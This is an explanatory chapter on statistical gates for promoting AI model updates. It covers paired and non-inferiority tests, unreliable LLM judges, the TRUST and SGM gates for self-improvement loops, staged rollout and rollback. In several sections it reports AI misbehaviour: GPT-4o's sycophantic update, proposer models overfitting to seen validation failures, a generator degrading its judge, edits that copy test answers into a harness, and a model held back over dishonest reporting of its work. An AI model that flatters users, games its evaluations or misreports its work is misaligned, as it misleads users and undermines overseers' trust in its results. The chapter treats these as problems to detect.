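But both models attempted the same tasks, and on 920 of them they got the same result. A **paired test** uses only the 80 tasks where they differed, of which B won 50 and lost 30. If the models were equally good, each of these would be a coin toss, and 80 tosses give 50 or more heads less than 2% of the time. The standard error of the difference is now:

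√(gains + losses − (gains − losses)²/*n*) / *n* = √(80 − 0.4)/1,000 = 0.89 points

The 95% confidence interval for B's lead is therefore about 0.3 to 3.7 points. The team would need nearly four times as many tasks to get the same precision without pairing.

This calculation assumes the tasks are independent, which fails if many come from the same source, such as ten bugs in one software project. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) develops paired tests for such grouped data. The method adds up the results within each group and estimates the noise from how much the group totals vary. In the paper's simulations, methods that ignored the groups made the results look more certain than they were.

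Suppose B's 1,000 tasks form 100 groups of ten, and the differences between the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.2 within each group. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as it would be if the tasks were independent, and the standard error is 1.5 points, so a lead like B's would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group, so eight attempts at each of 100 tasks provide much less information about new tasks than one attempt at each of 800 tasks.

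### Superiority for the target, non-inferiority for the guardrails

Let *d* be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, on a measure where higher is better. A **superiority test** assesses the evidence that *d* is above zero. A **non-inferiority test** assesses the evidence that *d* is above −*m*, where *m* is the largest loss the team will accept. The team sets *m* before the test.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the candidate is not worse than the incumbent by more than a chosen margin. A common mistake is to pass a guardrail because a test found no statistically significant deterioration. Small tests rarely find anything significant, so teams could pass more easily by testing less. In the running example, B had three unsafe outcomes and the incumbent had four. If these came from seven different test cases, the data show only that B causes no more than about three extra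 unsafe outcomes per 1,000. B would pass with a margin of five per 1,000, but that margin would allow an unsafe rate more than double the incumbent's. With a margin of two, B would fail for lack of data.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify combines superiority and non-inferiority tests when it tries a change on some of its users. The core of the rule is to release the change only if at least one success metric is significantly superior and every guardrail metric is significantly non-inferior. For example, a change meant to increase the time people spend on music must not cut the time they spend on podcasts by more than the margin.

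Under this rule, the success metrics need a correction for multiple tests, but the guardrails don't. If a team tests five independent success metrics at the 5% level and any one of them is enough for release, a useless change has a 23% chance of passing. The team should therefore test each at 1%. A candidate has to pass every guardrail, however, so one that is unacceptably slow has at most a 5% chance of getting past the latency test, and requiring it to pass other tests can only lower its chance of release.

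Requiring a candidate to pass every guardrail makes it more likely that a good candidate is rejected. A test's **power** is its chance of detecting a real effect, which here means passing a candidate that deserves to pass. If six independent tests each have 80% power, a good candidate passes all of them about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). To reach 80% overall, each test needs about 96% power, which takes nearly twice as many tasks. Schultzberg and colleagues instead divide the allowed 20% chance of failure equally among the tests. With one target and five guardrails, each test then needs 96.7% power, and overall power is at least 80% even if the metrics are correlated.

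They checked this in a simulation with five success metrics and five guardrails, where the change was truly beneficial and the metrics were independent:

| Correction | Share of beneficial changes approved |
|---|---|
| None | 25.5% |
| For false passes only | 32.3% |
| For false passes and for power | 85.9% |

The usual advice about multiple tests, which is to guard against false passes, left two-thirds of the good changes unapproved.

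Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any metric has significantly worsened, even within its margin. This helps when a team has chosen too generous a margin. If the margin is 3 points and a large test shows the candidate is 1 point worse, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test but fails this one. Other tests check the experiment itself, such as whether users were split between the versions as planned. A model gate could similarly check that both models attempted every task under the same time limit.

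Schultzberg and colleagues also observe that experimenters hesitate to name a guardrail when testing it would take too many users. If they consider the metric anyway when they decide, they haven't controlled the risk of a wrong decision. A team without enough data to test six guardrails with adequate power should choose fewer and say which dimensions it did not test.

### When the judge makes mistakes

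These tests account for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for mistakes in the grading. Zeloni and colleagues measured how well two language models, acting as judges, could detect answers that the retrieved documents did not support. They used 1,200 answers from 12 public datasets. As with the predictors of negative flips, they measured performance with AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5:

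| Judge | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.603 | 0.570–0.634 |
| GPT-4o | 0.783 | 0.756–0.807 |

The weaker judge was only a little better than guessing, but it always returned correctly formatted scores and plausible explanations, so a user would have seen no sign of the problem in its output. GPT-4o ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on another dataset. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. The reference labels also came from language models, though the benchmark's designers had calibrated them against human annotators. The variation between subjects is still a good reason to check a judge on the team's own material.

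An unreliable judge makes real differences look smaller:

measured difference = true difference × (share of good answers it accepts − share of bad answers it accepts)

Suppose a judge accepts 85% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. A true regression of 5 points then appears as 5 × (0.85 − 0.30) = 2.75 points, which is within a 3-point margin. Running more tasks would not correct this error, only measure the wrong figure more precisely. The team needs human labels for some of the answers to estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them.

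The gate that Zeloni and colleagues describe requires such a check for each new subject area. For serious decisions, they ask for at least 100 cases, labelled independently by two people. Until the judge passes, its scores can be used to send a release to a person for review, but not to block it. Changing the judge model cancels its approval.

A judge can also become unreliable as the candidates change. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained an image generator to satisfy a fixed judge. The judge's correlation with a panel of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved away from its starting point. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and less each time. Choosing among finished candidates puts less pressure on a judge than training directly against it, but a self-improvement loop that follows one judge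 for hundreds of rounds could cause a milder form of this problem. This is a good reason to keep labelling some recent outputs by hand.

Zeloni and colleagues also treat a missing result as a separate outcome. It can lead to human review or a verdict of "not evaluable", but never to promotion, so a crashed test can't help a candidate. If the judge returns an impossible score, the gate sends the case to a person instead of recording a zero, which nobody could later distinguish from a real complete failure.

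### Estimating the probability of a regression

The same gate compares versions by estimating the probability that the candidate is worse by more than a margin, normally 3 points. It first groups the test cases, for example into general and critical ones. If a version passes *k* of the *n* cases in a group, the gate represents its true pass rate by a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution, which narrows as the number of cases grows. It then draws a pass rate for each group and version from these distributions, weights the groups, and repeats this many times. The regression probability is the share of draws in which the candidate is worse by more than the margin.

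Suppose the incumbent passes 180 of 200 cases in a single group and the candidate passes 170. The observed drop is 5 percentage points, and the regression probability is about 0.72. By default, the gate blocks a candidate at 0.8 and sends it to a person from 0.5, so this candidate would go to review. With the same pass rates on 2,000 cases, the probability would be about 0.97 and the gate would block the candidate.

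Zeloni and colleagues tested the gate on simulated candidates that were 5 points worse than the incumbent, equally good, or 5 points better. They compared it with a naive gate that promotes any candidate whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points below the incumbent's. The ranges cover tests of 20 to 200 cases:

| Share promoted | Naive gate | Gate with review from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 5 points worse | 29.3–41.8% | 22.2–35.1% |
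| Equally good | 56.3–82.1% | 51.4–76.2% |
| 5 points better | 76.7–99.8% | 71.5–99.4% |

The statistical gate is safer, but it still promotes at least a fifth of the candidates that are 5 points worse. With its default review threshold of 0.5, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of them, no better than the naive gate, because the regression probability is below 0.5 whenever the observed drop is less than about 3 points. That is almost exactly the naive rule. Unlike the naive gate, though, the default setting distinguishes cases to review from cases to block.

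The main limitation is the amount of data. With 200 cases per version, the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points, while the bad candidates are only 2 points worse than the margin allows. With about 1,800 cases per version, even the naive gate would promote only 5% of them. A strict non-inferiority test (roughly a review threshold of 0.05) would promote under 2% of them with 200 cases, but it would promote only 22% of candidates that are as good as the current model.

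The gate also wastes some of its data by treating the two versions' results as independent when they come from the same cases. This overstates the uncertainty, which Zeloni and colleagues defend as cautious. It is cautious when a candidate looks acceptable, because the extra uncertainty may send it to review, but it can also send a candidate that looks clearly worse to review instead of blocking it. They plan a paired version, which should handle both kinds of candidate better.

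### Why accepting any higher score goes wrong

A self-improvement loop may compare hundreds of candidates on one validation set. The simplest rule, often called a greedy gate, accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. If every candidate were exactly as good as the incumbent, this gate would accept almost half of them. It also accepts many candidates that are slightly worse than the incumbent.

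Reusing the validation set is also a problem because the model that proposes changes usually sees which validation tasks failed, so it can write changes that help only on those tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a change that may have been accepted because of noise alone. In round 17 of one run on programming problems, a greedy gate accepted an instruction telling the agent to consider, before finishing, whether its program would pass the first supplied example. The change raised the validation score but lowered the score on held-out problems.

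*CoTrace* (2026), which alternates between improving a model and improving its harness, uses a rule of this kind. It runs each candidate on the same 102 tasks and accepts the candidate if newly solved tasks outnumber newly broken ones, or if the two are tied and the test ran without technical faults. Suppose a candidate is no better than the incumbent and ten tasks change result at random. Gains will outnumber losses 38% of the time, and counting ties raises the chance of acceptance to 62%. A worse candidate, for which each of the ten changes has only a 40% chance of being a gain, is still accepted 37% of the time.

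With this rule, *CoTrace* raised a small model from 78 solved tasks to 88, and a version using reinforcement learning reached 90. Repeated runs vary by about two tasks, so most of the improvement is probably real, but a single step of one or two tasks could easily be noise. The final scores are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the same 102 tasks used to choose which candidates to keep. A lucky score can also block a better candidate later, since the next candidate has to beat it. But the rule takes little compute and catches large losses, such as a candidate that would have lowered the score from 90 to 85.

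### How TRUST decides

Gao and colleagues propose a gate called TRUST, which limits the share of accepted updates that make the agent unacceptably worse, meaning that they lower its true score by at least a set margin. The margin is 10 points in their experiments, so a smaller drop does not count as an error.

TRUST then decides how much evidence to demand. The team sets an error budget for the whole run, and by default the gate spends an equal part in each round:

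level = (budget left / rounds left) × (updates accepted so far + 1)

evidence needed = 1 / level

With a budget of 0.1 and ten rounds, the first level is 0.1/10 × 1 = 0.01, so the required evidence is 100. It falls to 50 after one acceptance and to 20 after four. The requirement falls because the budget limits the share of accepted updates that are bad, and one bad update is a smaller share of five than of one.

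A language model can shift some of the budget towards rounds with promising candidates. It does this before the test, so poor choices waste budget but don't break the guarantee. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with the language model's help and 43.8% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

The evidence is an **e-value**, which works like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the candidate is unacceptably worse. If the claim is true, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. This holds even if the gambler checks after every bet and stops on reaching $100. An ordinary significance test lacks this protection, because repeated checking gives the candidate more chances to pass by luck.

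For each validation task, *y* is 1 if the candidate succeeds and the incumbent fails, 0.5 if they get the same result, and 0 if only the incumbent succeeds. TRUST multiplies its evidence by:

1 + *η* × (*y* − *u*)/*u*

Here *η* is the share of the winnings that the gambler bets, and *u* is the average *y* of a candidate exactly at the margin, (1 − 0.10)/2 = 0.45. With *η* = 0.5, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. A tie counts slightly in the candidate's favour because a candidate 10 points worse would lose more often than it won.

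TRUST uses up to 40 tasks per round. Six wins and 34 ties would bring the evidence to 110, enough for acceptance at the first level. An exact copy of the incumbent would tie on all 40 tasks, which would bring the evidence to only about 9. The real system averages the evidence from four bet sizes so that it does not depend on one choice of *η*.

The last step adjusts for reused tasks. TRUST draws its 40 tasks from a pool of 200, so after ten rounds about 89% of the pool has appeared. As that share grows, the gate raises *u* by an allowance of up to 0.01, to cover the possibility that reuse makes an unacceptable candidate look up to 2 points better than it is. The guarantee depends on the true bias being no larger, and Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate it. In one of their settings, raising the allowance from 0 to 0.03 cut the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement from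 23.3% to zero, but the final score was highest at 0.01.

Even if the assumption holds, the guarantee is modest. With the experiments' budget of 0.3, it means that on average no more than 30% of accepted updates make the agent at least 10 points worse. The results were much better. Across three benchmarks and two models, 2.78% of the updates accepted by TRUST brought no improvement on held-out tests, compared with 45.59% for the greedy gate.

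The margin can still allow a slow decline, because each candidate is compared only with the latest incumbent. Five successive updates that each lost 9 points would lower the score by 45 points, though none of them would count as an error. Researchers who study medical software call this "bio-creep". A team can guard against it by also testing each candidate against a fixed earlier version.

### Three ways to limit errors over many rounds

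Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with two other statistical gates. PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance in each round. The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM), which Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, developed, limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the entire run. Averaging the published results over the six combinations of benchmark and model gives:

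| Gate | What it limits | Final gain (points) | Accepted updates with no improvement | Improving updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Nothing | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | False acceptance in each round | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | Any false acceptance in the run | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | Share of acceptances that are errors | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The greedy gate ended only 1.2 points behind TRUST, and finished ahead in two of the six settings, although nearly half of its accepted updates brought no improvement. It made up ground by accepting many more of the good updates than TRUST did. TRUST's clearer advantage is stability. The largest drop from an earlier level averaged 5.0 points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST. Stability matters a great deal if people use the agent while it improves, and much less if a team will test the final version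 before anyone uses it.

The experiments also suited a cautious gate because the researchers gave the starting agent known weaknesses. Early candidates could therefore make improvements large enough to detect with 40 tasks. A mature agent may gain only one point per update, and TRUST would then reject most good updates.

PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance in each round, so false acceptances can still add up over many rounds. At the 5% level used here, 30 rounds of bad candidates could produce 1.5 false acceptances on average. That may be tolerable if later updates can repair the damage.

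SGM did badly in this comparison, partly because of the particular test. A Hoeffding bound assumes very little about the data, so it needs a large observed lead:

required lead = √(2 × ln(1/level) / number of tasks)

With the settings Gao and colleagues chose, a candidate needed to lead by 32 points on 40 tasks to pass in the first round, and by more in later rounds. SGM does not require this test, and the revised paper also describes one based on e-values. SGM's error limit is strict with either test. One of its schedules divides a total error allowance of 0.05 so that round *k* gets 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)). The tenth round then gets about 0.00045, and an e-value would have to reach 2,200 for a candidate to pass.

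Wu and colleagues' own results show that this strictness makes real improvements harder to detect. In one simulation, a test with up to 512 observations detected a moderate improvement 28.7% of the time at the 5% level but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth-round level. SGM made at least one false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for a gate that tested every round at 5%. But it needed more tests and ended with agents that were less useful. Almost all the errors it avoided were updates that made no difference, so the extra protection was hardly worthwhile.

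Confirming an update before accepting it can still be worthwhile. In another experiment, which adjusted the settings of a numerical method, a gate that relied on a quick screen of eight tasks accepted a harmful update in 76.5% of runs. SGM made no errors in 2,000 runs and ended with a slightly higher success rate, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. The simpler gate that tested each round at the 5% level also made no errors and used fewer evaluations than SGM.

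Wu and colleagues also ran SGM on a real training loop for an image classifier, testing each candidate on 25,000 random draws from a separate set of images. On 3,941 draws only the first candidate was right, and on 954 only the incumbent was, so the gate accepted the candidate. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but on the separate draws it alone was right 401 times and the incumbent alone 405 times, so the gate kept the incumbent. These two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to show how often it errs.

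A well-powered test of each candidate is probably enough for a company that replaces its live model a few times a year. Limiting the share of bad updates, as TRUST does, matters more in a loop with hundreds of rounds. SGM's limit makes most sense when a single bad update would be very damaging or impossible to undo.

### Applying these tests to six scores

TRUST and SGM each certify the average of a single bounded score, so neither works directly on a six-part evaluation vector. A team could combine the parts into a weighted sum, but the guarantee would then cover only the sum, which can improve while unsafe outcomes become more common.

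It is better to test each important dimension separately, requiring superiority on the target and non-inferiority on the rest. The gate keeps an e-value for each dimension and accepts the candidate only when all of them reach the required level. As with Spotify's guardrails, the team doesn't need to divide the error allowance among the dimensions. It still has to choose a margin for each one, since a 10-point margin may be tolerable for utility but would be far too large for unsafe outcomes.

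Some scores need converting before a gate can test them. "p95 latency is at most 5 seconds" means the same as "at most 5% of requests take longer than 5 seconds", and a gate can test that share because it is an average, unlike the p95 itself. Cost has no upper limit, so the team might cap the recorded cost at, say, $1 per task. Wu and colleagues warn that clipping a score changes what the test certifies. A candidate could have a lower average capped cost and still cost more in total because of a few tasks at $50 each. They also say their guarantee does not bound rare, catastrophic losses.

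Risk is the hardest dimension to test in every round, because a strict limit may require thousands of tests and a loop that uses 40 tasks per round can't run that many. The loop can reject obviously unsafe candidates in each round and leave the full risk test until a candidate is about to be deployed.

Bracha Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues introduced Pareto Testing in 2022 as a way to choose among many settings of a system when the choice must satisfy several risk limits at once. Suppose candidate B has 40 combinations of reasoning effort and retries. The team splits its test data in two and uses the first half to find the combinations on the Pareto front. It then ranks them by how likely they seem to meet all the limits, most likely first.

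The team tests the combinations in that order on the second half. A combination passes only if it passes the test for every limit at the 5% level, and testing stops at the first failure. The team can then choose the cheapest or most useful combination that passed. It doesn't need to divide the 5% by 40, because the first combination in the list that really breaks a limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Unless it passes, testing stops there or earlier.

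The method uses half the data only to choose the test order, and a poor order can end the testing before it reaches a good combination. It suits a single choice among the settings of a finished candidate. If a loop reused the second half of the data in every round, the proposer could learn from those results too, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

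## Running the gate from first test to rollback

Even if candidate B passes the extra adversarial tests it needs, the team still won't know how B handles real requests on busy servers or what users will think of its answers. The team can find out in seven steps, and users see B's answers only from the fourth step.

| Step | Scores that first become trustworthy | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
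| 1. Fix the dimensions, limits and margins | None | The team moves a limit after seeing which candidate it excludes |
| 2. Test offline | Utility on known tasks, disagreement, novelty | The candidate breaks too many tasks that the incumbent solves |
| 3. Run on copied traffic | Cost, latency | Bills or waits far exceed the offline estimates |
| 4. Serve a small share of users | Utility to real users | People repeat their requests, correct the answers or give up |
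| 5. Promote, hold or reject | None | A held candidate goes live because a deadline has arrived |
| 6. Monitor | Risk, as far as the monitors can detect it | A rare harm appears, or a score drifts past its limit |
| 7. Roll back if necessary | None | The old version no longer works |

### Before users see an answer

After writing down its limits, the team should run the incumbent through the gate. In the running example, the incumbent would fail for lack of adversarial tests, and it is better to learn that before anyone has a favourite candidate. The team should also submit a deliberately broken version to check that the gate rejects it.

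Offline tests are the first reliable source for utility, disagreement and novelty, because the current model and the candidate can attempt the same tasks and the team knows the right answers. The tests that need the least compute should run first, so that the team can reject a candidate that fails a quarter of the tasks the current model handles before running the 9,000 adversarial ones. The risk score from this step covers only the attacks the testers thought of.

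In the third step, called **shadow testing**, the service sends each request to both models but returns only the incumbent's answer. This shows what B costs and how long it takes to answer the real mix of requests, including at the busiest hour.

Shadow testing is harder with agents than with models that only answer questions. B must not pay an invoice that the incumbent has already paid, so it needs simulated tools, which make long tasks less realistic. Conversations are also less realistic, because a user's second message responds to the incumbent's first answer, and B soon has to continue a conversation it would have conducted differently. The team can count how often the two models' answers differ, but people must label a sample before it knows which answers were better.

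### Live users, and the way back

A test on a small share of users detects large failures quickly but takes much longer to detect small ones. Suppose the service handles 10,000 tasks a day, the incumbent succeeds on 80% and B gets 1% of the traffic. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the team would detect a 10-point drop in about a day, but a 2-point drop would take about 25 days. Giving B 10% of the traffic would reduce the time to detect a 2-point drop to three days, but would expose ten times as many people to B each day. These figures assume independent tasks, so detection would take longer if a few heavy users sent most of the requests. The team should assign each user to one version, because someone who gets both in one afternoon will find the service erratic.

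The gate then promotes a candidate that meets every requirement, rejects one that clearly breaks a hard limit, and holds one when the evidence isn't enough to decide. A hold needs an owner, a deadline and a list of the missing evidence. Otherwise, the candidate tends to be promoted eventually even though that evidence is still missing.

Monitoring is the first step with enough data to put a useful limit on the rate of rare harms. After 300,000 live tasks without a serious incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one in 100,000, provided monitoring would have detected any incident. It helps to leave a few users on the incumbent for some weeks, because if success falls in both groups, the users' requests have probably changed and replacing B would not help.

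Rollback returns the service to the old version. The team should set its triggers before launch and practise it once, because the old version may not be able to read memory the new one wrote, or the provider may have withdrawn the old model. Rollback also cannot recover a payment or unsend an email, so an agent that takes irreversible actions needs a stricter test before launch than one that drafts text.

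### Thirty-eight decisions by one gate

Maiorano published every decision of a self-testing gate over four weeks. It guarded a marketing assistant, made up of eight specialised agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had not yet reached outside customers. Whenever a developer merged a change into the main code, the gate put a bank of questions to the new build and scored five dimensions:

| Dimension | Required for promotion | Rejected below | Range over 38 runs |
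|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
| Keeping context during research | At least 90% | 63% | 100% every time |
| p95 latency | Under 15 s | Unclear | 8.0–14.6 s |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence coverage | At least 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

Evidence coverage is the share of questions requiring research whose answers cite a source. The gate promotes a build that meets all five thresholds and rejects one that falls below 70% of any threshold. It holds any other build and sends it to the engineers. Maiorano calls the rejection "ROLLBACK", although it happens before release.

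Using 70% for every dimension is convenient but hard to defend. A build that failed a third of its safety tests would only be held. The rule also makes no sense for latency, where lower is better. The paper's pseudocode ignores this, so a team that copied it would promote only builds with a p95 latency of at least 15 seconds, and none of the 38 runs was that slow. The published decisions correctly treat lower latency as better.

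The 38 runs covered more than 20 releases. The gate rejected the first two builds it tested, promoted the other 36 and held none. The two rejected builds had completed 100% of their tasks and passed 97% of their safety tests, but their evidence coverage was only 50%. Maiorano then replayed the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Both rejected builds would have passed if the gate had ignored evidence coverage, used only task success and latency, or used only conventional software tests. Removing the safety score did not change any decisions.

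In the replay, no other score detected the missing citations, which is a good reason to measure them separately. The replay is weaker evidence that the gate prevents serious failures, because the two builds counted as severe failures due to their evidence scores, so removing that score was bound to let them through.

Two of the other dimensions did little to distinguish the builds. The context score stayed at 100%. The safety score was identical in every run that used the same number of questions and changed only when the question bank did. Safety may have been stable, or the tests may have been too coarse to show a change.

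The gate originally had six dimensions. Two of them, task success and helpfulness, had a rank correlation of 1.00 over all 38 runs because the same code detected problems for both. Maiorano merged them, which was reasonable because counting one measurement twice adds no information. But the shared code also means that the gate had never measured helpfulness separately.

Task success fell over the four weeks as the question bank grew from 59 questions to 133. Maiorano attributes this to harder questions, which is plausible, but the agent could also have become slightly worse. Running a fixed set of questions alongside the new ones would have distinguished between the two explanations.

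Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts on 60 answers with those of two people and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gate had passed 40 of the answers and failed 20. The model agreed with the gate on 38 of the 60, or 63%. Much of that agreement could be chance, which **Cohen's kappa** corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

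Given how often each accepted an answer, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, so κ = (0.63 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Measured separately, κ with the gate was 0.17 for one of the two people and exactly 0 for the other. The two people agreed with each other only moderately, with a κ of 0.36.

Maiorano argues that the gate and the model catch different problems. This is partly right, because 16 of the gate's 20 failures were slow answers, and the model judges only the text, not how long it took. But the two also never rejected the same answer among the remaining 44. The gate failed four that the model accepted, and the model rejected nine that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented features and cut-off text. Four failures are too few for a firm conclusion, but nine faulty answers among the 40 that passed suggest that the gate's task-success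 score was too lenient.

The study covers one system, one author and two severe failures. The gate never returned a "hold" verdict, and no outside users tested whether the promoted builds were good. But the gate ran fast enough that a small team could test every change. The median run took under seven minutes, and each extra question added about six seconds.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

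In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed a review that included most of the steps above.

OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

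Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. It gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to the testers' vague unease, and released the model.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because it measured, among other results, the same thumbs-up ratings that one of the changes used as a reward in training. A model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would therefore do well in both training and the test. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check. It says each change had looked beneficial by itself, so testing them separately would not have been enough.

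The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the lack of a sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely.

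OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

GPT-4o stayed in service for most of another year. Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reports that OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after lawsuits over self-harm and delusions among users. It was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. The rollback had removed a bad update but could not improve the older model. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly over concerns about how honestly it reported its work, fits the promise to let a model's behaviour block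 its launch.

Measuring sycophancy also takes more than one number. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, which Anthropic describes as exceptions. A gate based only on the average across all subjects could miss a serious problem in either.

A tester's unexplained doubt should lead to a hold, during which the team tries to turn the doubt into a test. This case doesn't show that doubt should always stop a release, because testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and nobody writes post-mortems about those. For GPT-4o, the team could have shown the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compared its verdicts.

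### When a switch pays for itself

A candidate can pass every test and still not be worth the trouble of switching. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, study a company whose current model lacks some newly available data. A challenger that uses the data starts out weak and improves as examples accumulate. In slightly simplified form, the value of switching on day *t* is:

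value = *n* × (*T* − *t*) × (*G* − *c*) − *S*

Here *n* is the number of tasks per day, *T* − *t* is the number of days the new model will serve, *G* is the extra value it produces per task, *c* is its extra running cost per task and *S* is the one-off cost of switching.

For candidate B, *c* is minus 4 cents, because B is cheaper to run. Its success rate is 2 points higher, which is worth another cent per task if a solved task earns 50 cents. At 10,000 tasks a day, B gains $500 a day and repays the $20,000 cost of testing and migration in 40 days, compared with the 50 days calculated earlier from savings alone. But B also breaks 3% of tasks (negative flips), and if each one costs $1.67 more than an ordinary failure, perhaps in complaints and repairs, the 5-cent gain disappears.

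The company can also use the formula to decide whether to wait for a better version. Suppose B would serve for 100 days before another model replaces it, and 20 more days of work would raise its gain from 5 cents per task to 6. Before the one-off cost, switching now brings in $50,000, while waiting brings in 80 × 10,000 × $0.06 = $48,000. Waiting brings in less because a 20% higher gain per task doesn't make up for losing 20% of the days. The one-off cost is $20,000 either way, so it affects whether to switch but not when.

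Digalakis and colleagues prove this more generally. They assume that the challenger's shortfall from its eventual performance shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*ᵅ, where *N* is the number of examples and α measures how fast it learns. The best waiting time then grows roughly in proportion to *T*^(1/(1+α)). With α = 0.5, if a model will be useful for eight times as long, the best waiting time is about four times as long. This result assumes that the challenger costs as much per example to evaluate as to run. If retraining is expensive, it is better to stop earlier.

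One study tested three kinds of rule for deciding when to switch from an incumbent model to a challenger, using loans from the lending platform LendingClub. The incumbent used seven facts about each loan and was trained on 189,250 loans, while the challenger used 29 facts but started with only 500 loans. The best time to switch was at around 7,500 loans with a simple model and expensive training, and at around 31,500 with a more complex model and cheaper training.

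A single evaluation at a fixed time worked well only if the team happened to choose the right time. A rule that evaluated repeatedly but ignored future improvement sometimes discarded a good challenger because of noisy early results. The best rule extended the recent trend, allowed for uncertainty and stopped when more waiting no longer looked worthwhile. It came close to the best possible result in both cases. The main experiments set the one-off switching cost to zero, so they are better evidence about timing than about whether a migration is worth its cost.

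A finished model from an outside provider does not improve while the customer waits, so waiting brings only more evidence or the chance that a better model will appear.

In *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, Dutta (2026) measured how useful that evidence is by replaying 48 weeks of cryptocurrency trading. The models predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next five minutes. Roughly every four weeks, the system copied the current model, retrained the copy on recent data and ran both for a week without using the copy's predictions. The copy took over only if its average error was lower by a margin Dutta had set using earlier data. Both models kept learning during the trial, so the copy had to beat an up-to-date incumbent rather than a month-old version.

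The gate promoted 114 of 528 retrained models. Dutta compared its errors with those of three simpler policies:

| Policy | How much lower the gate's error was |
|---|---|
| Replace the model immediately after every retraining | 0.147% |
| Wait a week, then replace it regardless of the result | 0.076% |
| Never replace it, only let it keep learning | 0.043% |

All three differences are tiny, though their 95% intervals exclude zero. Never replacing the model beat both policies that always replaced it, so the retrained models did harm on average, and retraining helped only when a test chose which models to use. In the second half-year, the model that did better in the week's trial also did better over the following three weeks only 74% of the time.

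The gate was much more valuable when the retraining method was bad. With a different type of model, automatic replacement raised the average error from 1.07 to between 12 and 16. The gate rejected 236 of 240 retrained models and kept the error at 1.07. The best argument for a gate is probably that it limits the damage when retraining goes wrong, even if it adds little in an ordinary month.

Dutta's results come from historical data, mostly from one exchange, and a lower forecasting error does not necessarily mean a trading profit. The setting also suits shadow testing unusually well, because each forecast can be checked against market data within five minutes. A team with a customer-service agent would have to pay people to label the answers.

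### Who controls the gate

Whoever proposes a candidate, whether an engineer with a launch date or software that rewrites itself, should not be able to change the tests, the limits or the record of the decision. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-improvement loop built around this separation. One agent does the tasks, a second grades the results, a third studies the failures and edits the harness, and a fourth decides whether to accept the edits.

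The fourth agent first checks each edit for cheating. It rejects an edit that copies test questions and their answers into the harness, or that adds more than five worked examples to a file. The editing agent gets the reason for a rejection and up to three chances to revise. An edit that passes must then do at least as well as the current version on the latest 40 tasks, and score no more than 2.5 percentage points (one task) lower on each of the two previous batches. At the end of each round, the system keeps the version that does best on a separate validation set.

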